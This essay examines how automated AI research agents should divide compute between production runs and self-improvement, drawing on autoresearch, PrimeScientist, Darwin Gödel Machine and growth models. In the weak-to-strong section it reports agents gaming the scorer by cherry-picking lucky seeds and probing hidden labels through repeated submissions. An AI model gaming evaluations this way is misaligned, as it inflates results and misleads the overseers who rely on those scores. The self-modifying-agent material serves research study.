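# How automated AI researchers should split compute between running current methods and improving them

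## The choice an automated researcher faces

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and decides what to try next. Its compute budget is the limited processor time available for running both the agent and its experiments. The agent can use part of this budget for production runs, which apply the current method to the assigned research problem. It can use the rest for method improvement, which means changing the search procedure, the tools, the agent's own code or the model so that later research goes better. Method improvement is called self-investment when the agent directs it at itself or its successors.

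People disagree about how to divide the compute. Some would mostly run current methods and spend little compute on changing them. Others would improve the methods early, because gains compound. There is also a case for allocating compute to improvement in stages and stopping if early results disappoint, as drug companies do with candidate medicines. Few writers have addressed this exact question, so much of the reasoning comes from finance, economics and drug development, and only partly applies to AI research.

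### One turn of the loop

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026, is a small working example of such an agent. According to Garry's List, only three of its files matter. The first prepares the data and scores the results, and the agent may not change it. The second is a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. A human writes the third, a page of plain-text instructions for doing the research.

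In each cycle, the agent reads the current script and the log of earlier attempts, then makes an edit, such as raising the learning rate or changing the activation function. It trains the model for about five minutes, and the scoring code measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next attempt from there; otherwise it discards the edit. The cycle repeats about twelve times an hour, or about a hundred times a night, without anyone's approval.

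The five-minute limit saves money and also means that every experiment compares two scripts at equal training time, whatever the agent has changed. A larger model, for example, completes fewer training steps in five minutes, so it scores better only if each step improves it enough to make up for having fewer of them.

Karpathy also let the agent run for about two days. According to Verdent, it kept 20 improvements from 700 experiments (about 3%), and together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

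### What the compute pays for

This loop uses compute for the agent's inference (running the language model that reads the log and writes the edits), for the experiments, and for the evaluation that scores them. A company that builds frontier models also needs compute for the large training runs that turn successful ideas into a product.

AI research now uses a substantial amount of inference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents there ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that OpenAI doesn't pay list prices internally, and that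 how long agents run may have little to do with how much useful research they produce.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rough cost for a whole project. Agents spent 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the project measured. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. Monitoring agents also uses compute. Mink cites an OpenAI estimate from August that puts it at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads.

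The newest published breakdown of a whole company's compute comes from Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing for its stock market listing. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of under a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, without a breakdown.

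Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between R&D and inference that year, after giving R&D a higher share in 2024.

The training runs that produce released models take a surprisingly small share of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, it estimates 12.3% and 22.6% over twelve-month periods ending in mid-to-late 2025. The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. For OpenAI,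 it also includes what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, which are rehearsals for a final run. The error bars on these estimates are wide. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of actual computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

Neither division matches the split between production runs and method improvement. For an agent assigned to find better training recipes, an experiment on a new recipe is a production run. If that recipe is then used to train the model behind next year's agents, the same experiment has also improved the method, and an R&D total does not separate the two.

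### Which idea, or which method

Anthropic expects that as agents take over running experiments, the question will become which experiments are worth running. This is the problem of exploration versus exploitation, which means choosing between trying something untested and refining the best result so far. It is easy to confuse with a different choice, between working on the problem and working on the method.

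Autoresearch explores crudely because every attempt starts from the best script to date. The agent improves in small steps and can get stuck where no single edit helps, even if a larger redesign would. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent as a search policy, which picks the candidate solution to work on, plus a set of operators, which turn one candidate into another. The paper compares three search policies. Greedy search always builds on the current best candidate, as autoresearch does. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and generates new ones from it. Monte Carlo tree search divides its trials between branches that have scored well and branches it has barely tried.

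Each of these policies divides a budget among candidate answers to the assigned problem. An agent that uses half its runs to try strange architectures is exploring heavily, but all its compute still goes to production runs. The method changes when somebody replaces the greedy policy with tree search, or rewrites the instructions instead of editing the training script. How much to explore and whether to improve the method both depend on the remaining budget. But exploring mostly teaches the agent about the assigned problem, while a better method can make up for the compute used to develop it by helping with problems that nobody has assigned yet.

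Usage data suggest that people at OpenAI still make most of these decisions. Agents now do more of every kind of research work than they did in January, but high-level planning is still a very small fraction of what they write.

### Four levels of method improvement

The easiest things to change are the search settings, which determine how long each run lasts, how many runs go in parallel, and how small a gain counts as an improvement. For example, letting autoresearch train for ten minutes instead of five takes a one-line edit, but the scores already in the log can then no longer be compared with new ones.

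A researcher can make a deeper change by altering the search procedure itself. Toledo and colleagues tried different pairings of policy and operators on MLE-bench lite, a set of past data-science competitions from Kaggle. Their best pairing raised the share of attempts that would have won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%, an increase of about a fifth. The gain depended on how the policy and operators worked together, so replacing only one of them may help less. The medal rate also doesn't account for the compute used to find the best pairing, which anyone repeating the exercise would need as well.

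The level below the search procedure is the agent's own code, made up of its prompts, tools, memory and the program that links the model's calls. An agent that can rewrite a training script can often rewrite this code too, so it can spend compute directly on improving itself. In Autoresearch, however, the human writes the agent's instructions.

The deepest level is the underlying model. Turing Post distinguishes today's self-improving agents, which mostly change their prompts, tools, memory and code, from full recursive self-improvement, which would change the data, architectures and training methods that produce a stronger successor. A new model usually needs its own training runs, so this improvement takes the most compute to attempt. It also has the widest reach, because every agent that runs on the model benefits.

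### When an improvement pays for itself

In the simplest case, whether an improvement at any level is worth attempting depends on four numbers. They are the compute budget B, the compute C needed for the attempt, the probability q that it works, and the factor m by which success multiplies productivity, meaning output per unit of compute. AI developers already use a measure similar to m. In a passage that Willison quotes, apparently from Anthropic, a 4x "compute multiplier" means that 25 units of compute can train a model that used to need 100.

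Measure output so that one unit of compute under the current method yields one unit of output. An agent that spends everything on production runs gets B. An agent that attempts the improvement first has B − C left. With probability q it turns this into m(B − C). With probability 1 − q the attempt fails, the old method stays in place, and the agent gets B − C. Its expected output is

(B − C)(1 + q(m − 1)),

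which is larger than B exactly when

q(m − 1)(B − C) > C.

On the left is the extra output to expect from the remaining budget, and on the right the output given up to pay for the attempt. (This is ordinary investment arithmetic carried over to AI research, rather than a rule taken from the labs' own practice.)

Counting C at its full value is reasonable if the compute has other good uses, and it seems to. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

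For example, an attempt might use 100 units of compute (C = 100), have a 20% chance of working (q = 0.2), and raise productivity by 50% if it works (m = 1.5).

| Budget | Output without the attempt | Output if it works | Output if it fails | Expected output with the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 900 | 990 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,850 | 1,900 | 2,090 |

The attempt loses 10 units on average with the smaller budget and gains 90 with the larger one. The improvement itself is the same in both rows, but the larger budget leaves more later work in which to make up for the compute the attempt uses. Rearranging the rule gives B − C > C/(q(m − 1)), so in this case the attempt gains on average only if more than 1,000 units of work follow it, which means a total budget above 1,100. Even with 2,000 units, the agent ends up worse off four times in five, so someone with a single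 budget and a deadline might reasonably decline.

Karpathy's two-day run cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which gives an m of about 1.12 for training models of that kind. Ignoring the agent's inference, if an hour of the search uses as much compute as an hour of the training it speeds up, the search saves as much compute as it used after about 218 trainings. This calculation sets q to 1 because we already know the search succeeded. The 20 successes in 700 experiments give the success rate of single edits, not q, which is the chance that the whole campaign produces something worth having.

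The m in the rule has to cover all the work in the budget, so a speedup on one task can overstate it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the starting speed, but that didn't make anyone's research 52 times as productive. Suppose final training runs use a tenth of a research program's compute, and a discovery cuts the compute needed for those runs alone to a quarter. A program that used to need 100 units of compute now needs 92.5, so m is about 1.08.

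The rule assumes that an agent commits all the compute for an attempt upfront, at known odds of success. In practice, an agent learns as it works and can stop early. If it sees after using 20 of 100 units of compute that an idea is hopeless, it can save the other 80. An improvement may also reduce the compute needed for the next one or multiply its effect, which the rule misses because it counts only one attempt. Both omissions make the rule undervalue attempts to improve methods.

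Errors in q and m can change the decision in either direction, even when they are not large. With a budget of 2,000, the attempt in the table breaks even at a q of about 0.105. If the true chance is 0.1 instead of 0.2, expected output is 1,995, less than the 2,000 from running the current method alone. Cutting the gain from 50% to 25%, with q still at 0.2, has the same effect.

Estimates of m are also shaky because they tend to come from small tests, whose gains don't always hold at larger scale. The roughly 20 changes that autoresearch found on a small model all carried over to models twice as deep, according to VibeCodeHQ. The agents in Anthropic's $18,000 project beat the human researchers by a wide margin, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

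## The case for mostly running the methods already in hand

The simplest argument for running current methods is that compute budgets are finite. As the budget runs down, less work remains in which an improvement can make up for the compute spent developing it.

The other arguments are empirical. Attempts to improve a method often fail, and agents use their existing methods so badly that repairing those methods may take less compute than replacing them. The view opposes using a lot of compute on changes that may never recover it, but allows repairs that take little compute and help quickly. Such repairs easily pass the break-even test, and some of the best evidence for the view comes from them.

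### How often improvements fail

One common way to improve an agent is to let it rewrite its own code, or harness. The agent works through a set of tasks, reads the logs, revises the harness and tries again. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works better than using the same compute for more attempts with the old harness. They gave each approach five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models.

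A single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of the tasks. Without tests to check the answers, the agents solved 67.4% after five rounds of rewriting the harness. Making five attempts with the original harness and using the model to select one answer gave 72.3%. When the agents could use the tests, they solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once during the five rounds of rewriting. Five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%, and five successive attempts, each informed by the one before, solved 87.1%.

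More elaborate search procedures don't reliably help either. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning problems, giving each the same model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. A four-stage tree search came first, with an average improvement of 0.193 on a normalized scale. Autoresearch, the simplest of the six, scored 0.192. A Monte Carlo tree search agent that Toledo and colleagues developed for Kaggle contests came last.

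Evidence about what makes a method better can also be short-lived. In February 2026, Zou and colleagues concluded from an eight-task version of the same benchmark that agents do better when they explore more diverse solutions. In May, with 18 tasks and a somewhat different measure of diversity, they found no significant link. Anyone who had rebuilt an agent around the first result would have spent compute on an effect that the larger test did not confirm.

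### When a computation is worth its cost

The theory behind this view is older than language models. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed rational metareasoning for game-playing programs, which must decide how long to examine possible moves before making one. *On optimal game-tree search using rational metareasoning* (1989) treats each step of the search as a decision, like a move in the game, and *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) sets out the general approach. A computation is worth doing only if the expected improvement in the eventual decision outweighs the time it takes. It has no value if no possible result would change the decision.

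Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, put this in a form that is easy to work through. An agent must choose one of several options of uncertain value. It can run simulations first, at a cost of c each, and it stops whenever it likes. If it stops after N simulations, it picks the option with the highest expected value given the results, so it should aim to maximize the expectation of

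(value of the best-looking option) − cN.

Suppose an agent must choose between an option known to succeed half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Either choice has an expected success rate of 0.5. If the agent simulates the uncertain option once and sees a success, its estimate for that option rises to 5/9, so it picks that one. If it sees a failure, it picks the known option at 1/2. Its expected success rate is now 0.528 on average, a gain of about 0.028. Knowing the true rate would bring a gain of 0.083, which is the value of perfect information. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of simulations is at most this value divided by the amount each simulation reduces the payoff. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.01, the agent should run no more than about eight on average.

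They apply the idea to one-off selection problems and Go. Extending it to an automated researcher means treating a change of method as one more computation, whose benefit is better research later.

### How PrimeScientist uses the remaining budget

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) introduces an agent, PrimeScientist, whose search rule takes the remaining budget into account. A planner writes research plans and a coding agent carries them out. In the main experiments, both draw on one budget of 1.5 million tokens per task, so tokens used for planning are unavailable for research attempts.

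The planner first drafts a plan from the task description. The coding agent writes the code, runs the experiments and analyzes the results, and an evaluator scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The planner reads the score and the log, then proposes up to three new plans, each based on a substantially different hypothesis. These become branches below the first plan. Repeating this process builds a tree of plans, and the agent can return to a direction it left untested earlier.

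To choose what to do next, the agent starts at the top of the tree and picks a branch at random at each fork, favoring those with better scores. If it arrives at an untested plan, the coding agent runs it. If it arrives at a tested one, the planner writes new plans below it. The value Q of a branch is the average score of the tested plans in it, and the chance of picking the branch is proportional to Q^α, where

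α = min(1/r, 10)

and r is the share of the token budget left. (An untested plan has no score yet, so the rule combines its parent's value with the planner's own guess at how well it will do.) A plan that scores more than 0.05 below the value of its parent's branch drops out of the search.

For a fork between branches valued at 0.8 and 0.4, the rule works out as follows.

| Budget left | Exponent α | Chance of picking the better branch |
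|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 99.9% |

The branch values are the same in every row. Early in the project, the weaker branch is worth trying fairly often because many later attempts could use what the agent learns from it. Near the end, the agent has little time left to use that information.

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with autoresearch at equal token budgets on FIRE-Bench, where agents try to rediscover the findings of published AI papers, and on AutoLab, where they mostly try to make programs run faster without breaking them.

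| Test | PrimeScientist's score | Autoresearch's score | PrimeScientist's attempts | Autoresearch's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench, 12 tasks | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13.3 | 27.0 |
| FIRE-Bench without the largest gain | 0.753 | 0.727 | 13.5 | 27.1 |
| AutoLab, 8 tasks | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| AutoLab without the largest gain | 0.505 | 0.506 | 10.3 | 19.0 |
| AutoLab, 6 tasks, smaller model, three runs each | 0.436 | 0.436 | 21.6 | 28.4 |

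PrimeScientist's headline improvement on FIRE-Bench is 10.3%, but much of it comes from a single task, on whether models favor certain positions in multiple-choice questions. Without that task, the improvement is 3.7%. On AutoLab, its whole advantage comes from one task where autoresearch scored zero. Its more consistent result is reaching about the same score with far fewer attempts. This could save a lot of experiment compute if each attempt involves training a model, but it doesn't save tokens, since planning took 38% of tokens in an AutoLab breakdown.

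Planning is also worth its compute only if enough work follows it. On an AutoLab task about speeding up a database, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 and autoresearch scored 0.52 with 250,000 tokens. With a million tokens, PrimeScientist scored 0.57 and autoresearch scored 0.54.

To isolate the effect of the selection rule, Yu and colleagues replaced it while keeping the planner, the coding agent and the tree. Over eight tasks, the original rule averaged 0.598. Always taking the best branch averaged 0.563, the standard rule for Monte Carlo tree search 0.551, and picking at random 0.546. In a second test, with a smaller model and six tasks, the changing exponent averaged 0.537. A fixed exponent of 10 averaged 0.507, and an exponent of 0, which ignores the scores, averaged 0.502. Oddly, an exponent of 3 did worse than either, at 0.452. Each fixed rule had only two runs per task, so the averages are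 imprecise and much of the spread may be noise.

Most of these results come from single searches. Yu and colleagues matched tokens but not GPU-hours, and one attempt can involve far more training than another. They also held the agent's method fixed, so the results concern how to divide production runs among plans. They don't show that compute used to develop a better planner would have returned less. PrimeScientist is an improvement on autoresearch, and the token budgets exclude what it took to develop it.

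### Compute that agents waste

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, August 2026) examined where compute goes inside a run of two open-source tree-search agents, AIDE and ML-Master. The agents, both using the small model GPT-5-mini, worked on nine prediction contests with tabular data. Each had two hours on 22 processor cores and ran ten times per contest.

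The agents kept solving the same bugs. When an attempt crashed, the error was passed only to the next attempt in the same branch, so other branches ran into it again. In AIDE's runs, 46% of attempts hit a bug that the same run had already hit. The agents also stopped without tuning their models' settings when plenty of budget remained, and they kept returning to dead ends or writing nearly identical programs. They mostly ignored data analysis. When the researchers inserted a misleading analysis, AIDE acknowledged it in 21% of cases and it affected the choice of input variables in 5%, with no consistent effect on scores.

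The most effective repair was a shared list of errors. After each crash, the system records a short description of the error, then adds the fix once an attempt gets past it. Every later attempt starts with that list. The underlying model was the same throughout, but repeated bugs fell from 46% to 7.8% of attempts. All 90 of AIDE's runs produced a valid submission, up from 73, and the number that would have placed in the top 10% of human entrants rose from 22 to 38. ML-Master's top-10% count rose from 18 to 29.

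Instructions to tune more thoroughly raised AIDE's scores in seven of the nine contests, by as much as 0.388. But the largest gain may have little to do with tuning, because four of AIDE's ten unmodified runs in that contest produced no valid submission, and counting those runs as zeros would account for the entire difference.

A third repair switched the agent to Thompson sampling for choosing between branches. The agent keeps a probability distribution for how good each branch is, draws a random value from each distribution and follows the branch with the highest value, so it still sometimes tries branches it knows little about. With the other settings held fixed, this cut AIDE's failed runs from 33 to 15 out of 90. The change did more to prevent failures than to raise the best scores.

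Even modest repairs can hurt performance. A change to the search reward that pushed AIDE toward more tuning sometimes made ML-Master worse, because it led the agent to write tuning code that crashed. ML-Master's memory recorded the crash but not the cause, so it kept trying variants of the same code. The full study also took more than a thousand two-hour runs. That much compute is justified if the benefits are spread over everyone who uses these agents, but not for somebody with a few contests to enter. Stronger models may also repeat fewer bugs than GPT-5-mini, which would leave less waste to recover.

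### Agents that get stuck on one idea

Longer runs waste compute in a different way. In *Fork-and-Flush* (October 2026), Cai, Ziakas and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and most of the gaps remained after a good deal more compute. To see why, the researchers had a language model judge which solutions took similar approaches, and they mapped the solutions using its judgments. Each run tended to stay in one region of the map, which they call an idea basin. The agent settled on an approach early and spent the rest of its budget refining it.

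Their fix interrupts the run on a schedule. Four agents start separately, and the one with the best score continues. After one third and two thirds of the budget, the system makes four copies of the leading agent. Each copy keeps the files but loses the conversation that produced them, so it has to work out from scratch what to try next. Each copy gets about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues.

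This exploration takes a lot of compute, with the six losing copies in the two later rounds using about 36% of the budget. Even so, across 13 tasks at equal compute, the method averaged 0.78 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. It had the highest average on every task except a cryptanalysis problem, where the single long run did best. On the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested the parts separately, clearing the conversation alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, copying alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

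These results partly support the case for existing methods, since the gains came from the same model with the same tools. But they show that more compute for the current approach can bring very little improvement. They are also some evidence against PrimeScientist's rule of exploring less as the budget runs down, because in one run on a shape-packing task, a copy made after 71% of the budget was gone switched to a quite different approach and won.

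### What agents achieve when people choose the problem

An $18,000 Anthropic project gives a sense of how much existing agents can do without any investment in better ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had closed 23% after a week of tuning four existing methods.

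People had chosen the problem, the datasets and the score, and had given each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. When nine agents worked without these directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own labels. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Writing a list of directions takes almost no compute, so this change of method was well worth making.

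In early tests, agents with a fixed workflow (propose, plan, code, test, run, analyze) performed worse than agents without one. The agents without a fixed workflow would run a small experiment first and commit to full training only if it worked. Giving the agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance also led to much worse results.

The 97% probably overstates what the agents learned. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and coding, while a second carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within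 the noise. The project also didn't include agents that first spent part of the $18,000 improving themselves, so it can't show which use of the money was better.

### The danger of locking in a poor method

The main objection is that a rule favoring current methods can lock in a poor one. In metareasoning, finding the best sequence of computations is usually too hard, so a common shortcut values each computation as if it were the last. Suppose the current method solves 58% of problems, and a new one solves either a third or two thirds, with equal probability. One successful trial raises the estimate for the new method only to 56%, still below the current method's 58%. An agent using the shortcut therefore never runs the trial, however little compute it takes. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 60%, and there is an even chance that the new method is better. Hay and colleagues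 show that the shortcut errs in this direction in general. Whenever the shortcut favors another computation, the best policy does too, but the shortcut often stops too early.

Low early scores cause a similar problem. Many search agents borrow their rules from bandit problems, where trying a bad option means accepting a bad outcome. Hay and colleagues point out that simulating a bad option doesn't have that consequence, so agents that follow these rules too rarely test options that currently look weak. A new method often looks weak at first because nobody has tuned it yet. PrimeScientist doesn't use a standard bandit rule, but it also gives low-scoring branches fewer chances to recover, and it can prune a plan after one bad result.

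Separate budgets make projects more likely to pass up worthwhile improvements. Imagine ten projects with 500 units of compute each, and an improvement that must be used for 1,000 units of later work before it makes up for the compute spent developing it. Each project is right to decline if it counts only its own work, so all ten keep using the old method, even though their combined 5,000 units would be enough to justify the improvement.

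How much this matters depends on how well current methods suit the problem. Zou and colleagues found that autoresearch does well on problems where small edits often help and stalls where they rarely do. They built an agent that starts in the same greedy way but explores several branches once progress stops, and it outperformed all six others. Wang and colleagues' agents gained nothing from rewriting their harnesses on command-line tasks, but they did gain on long, unfamiliar games. With equal budgets, revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed one by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. The games left more room for improvement and gave detailed feedback along the way.

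Someone who favors current methods can accept all this and explore more whenever progress stalls. But exploring more candidate answers helps only if the agent's method can find a better one, and the agent can't tell from a flat score whether the problem or the method is the obstacle. Testing whether it's the method requires changing the method, as Bilevel Autoresearch does by having an outer loop write new search procedures for an inner one.

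## The case for investing early in better methods

An improvement made in the first week of a project raises the output of every later week. If it also makes the agent better at finding improvements, the next one takes less compute. People who favor early investment therefore accept low output at the start in return for a much more productive agent later.

### Invest first, then produce

A simple growth model, like those economists use for saving and investment, shows how strong this argument can be, although its assumptions are generous when applied to AI research.

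An agent has the same amount of compute every day for T days. Each day it puts a share s of it into production runs and the rest into improving itself. Its capability A starts at 1 and grows at the rate g(1 − s), where g is the growth rate when all the compute goes to improvement. Its output each day is sA.

Suppose it is day t, so T − t days remain. A day of production yields A units. A day of improvement yields nothing now but raises capability by about gA, which adds gA units to each remaining day of production. Improvement is the better use of the day when

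g(T − t) > 1,

or in other words when more than 1/g days remain. That makes 1/g the payback horizon. (Far from the end, the case for improvement is stronger still, because extra capability also speeds up later improvement.) Splitting the day's compute doesn't help, since every unit of it faces the same comparison. The best plan is to spend everything on improvement until day T − 1/g and everything on production after that.

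If an agent improves its methods until day τ and then switches to running them, its capability stays at e^(gτ) and it produces e^(gτ)(T − τ) units in total, where g is the daily growth rate and T is the project's length in days. Total output is highest when the agent switches with 1/g days left. With growth of 5% a day, that is 20 days, so in a 60-day project the agent should switch on day 40.

| Day of the switch | Capability after it | Days of production | Total output |
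|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 40 | 109 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 30 | 134 |
| 40 | 7.4 | 20 | 148 |
| 50 | 12.2 | 10 | 122 |

Investing first yields about two and a half times as much as producing from the start. Switching from improving methods to running them loses 9% of the maximum output if done ten days early and 18% if done ten days late. If methods improve by 1% a day, investing is worthwhile only when more than 100 days remain. The whole project is shorter than that, so the agent should never invest.

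So the outcome depends almost entirely on g, which nobody knows in advance. An agent that expects 5% daily growth but gets 1% and keeps to its plan ends up with about 30 units, half of what it would have had by never investing in improvement. Switching on day 40 beats never investing only if g is above about 2.7% a day. The plan also produces no output for the first 40 days, so a sponsor who cancels before then gets nothing.

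The model also assumes that improvement never gets harder. If each day of improvement adds a fixed 0.05 to capability instead of 5%, total output is (1 + 0.05τ)(60 − τ), which peaks at 80 units when the agent switches from improving its methods to running them on day 20. The advantage over never investing shrinks from 88 units to 20. A ceiling on capability also reduces the advantage. If capability grows by 5% a day but can't go above 2, the agent reaches the limit after 14 days and produces about 92 units. Growth may also slow because better ideas still need compute for experiments.

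The rule can also fail when the end date moves, because it depends only on the days remaining, not on the days already spent. If someone keeps extending the project so that 60 days always remain, g(T − t) is 3 every day, and the agent invests every day and never produces anything, even though each decision is correct given that day's end date. A constant risk of cancellation doesn't solve this. With a 2% chance of cancellation each day, the project's expected remaining life is always 50 days, longer than the 20-day payback horizon. Diminishing returns do eventually stop the agent from investing. In the version where each day of improvement adds 0.05 to capability, the agent would switch to production on day 40, when capability reaches 3 and another day of improvement adds no more output over the next 60 days than a day of production yields at once.

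### An outer loop that rewrites the search

Real systems give some idea of how large the gains are, though none measures g directly. The smallest is *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, first posted in March 2026), which puts a second loop around the one in Karpathy's autoresearch.

The inner loop is ordinary autoresearch, except that the language model can change only the values of settings in the training script. Each run consists of 30 five-minute experiments. After every five experiments, a middle layer reads the results, freezes settings that have repeatedly failed to help and suggests where to search next.

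The outer loop changes the search code after every ten experiments. It makes four calls to the same language model that runs the inner loop. In the first, the model reads the search code and the results so far, and lists techniques from neighboring fields that might help. In the second it picks one, in the third it specifies how the technique will fit into the existing code, and in the fourth it writes the Python. If the new code loads without errors, the inner loop continues with it. Otherwise the system restores the old version.

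Qu and Lu ran four combinations of these loops, three times each. The scores are changes in validation loss (the trained model's error on unseen text, in bits per byte) from a starting level of about 1.1, so lower is better.

| Loops running | Three repeats | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Inner only | −0.009, −0.008, −0.011 | −0.009 ± 0.002 |
| Inner and middle | −0.000, −0.010, −0.009 | −0.006 ± 0.006 |
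| Inner, middle and outer | −0.065, −0.011, −0.058 | −0.045 ± 0.030 |
| Inner and outer | −0.001, −0.063, −0.039 | −0.034 ± 0.031 |

The full system improved the loss five times as much as the inner loop alone. Each run had two outer sessions, which each added about three minutes and four model calls, for a total of about six minutes on top of 150 minutes of training. Qu and Lu matched the number of experiments rather than total compute, but the extra compute was only enough for roughly one more experiment. The inner loop alone kept repeating the same two changes and discarded up to 22 attempts in a row, so one more experiment would probably not have made up the difference.

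The outer loop's contribution is less clear. In every run with a large gain, the search found that a smaller batch size works better. (The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update, so a smaller one allows more updates in five minutes.) The original setting seems to suit a faster chip than the one Qu and Lu used. The inner loop always tried a larger batch first, and when that failed, it never tried a smaller one. In one successful run, the outer loop had added a tabu search, which stops the agent from returning to settings it tried recently. But two of the three runs without the middle layer also found the smaller batch, even though the system had not successfully applied the new code in those runs. The discovery may be partly luck, and three repeats are too few to tell.

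All of these results come from one training problem. The argument for early investment depends on the new search code helping with later problems, which Qu and Lu didn't test.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Self-modifying coding agents fit the model more closely, because the program they improve is also the one making the improvements. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

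The system starts with a single coding agent that has only a command line and a file editor. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code, producing a child that uses the same underlying language model. The child then attempts 10 coding tasks, and another 50 if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents then attempt 200. Every child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent, because a later descendant may perform well.

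After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts its cost at more than $22,000.

The rise from 20% to 50% in two weeks wasn't steady, so the average of 6.5% a day overstates the case for investing first. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a reanalysis of the runs, found no sign that better agents make better edits, and the average change in score from an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

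Self-editing did have one clear advantage. On SWE-bench, when agents edited themselves, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. In a control run where the original agent made all the edits, the share fell from 42% to 23% as the code moved away from the original. That is a good reason to let the editor change along with the code, but it isn't the compounding in the model, where every day of improvement adds the same percentage.

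#### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parent agents mostly by their own scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) showed in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores are a poor guide to which agents will have good descendants. On two benchmarks, the measures that earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-run improvement.

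The system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent X passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 12 of 40. Agent Y passes 4 of 10, and its descendants pass 22 of 40. X itself has the better score, but its clade has passed 36% of its tests and Y's has passed 52%, so the search is more likely to build on Y. This estimate correlated with long-run improvement at 0.78 and 0.63. The system runs tests one at a time, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops using compute.

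It solved 56.7% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3% and used 2.38 times as many processor-hours. The difference in score is only two tasks, so the saving in compute is the more convincing result.

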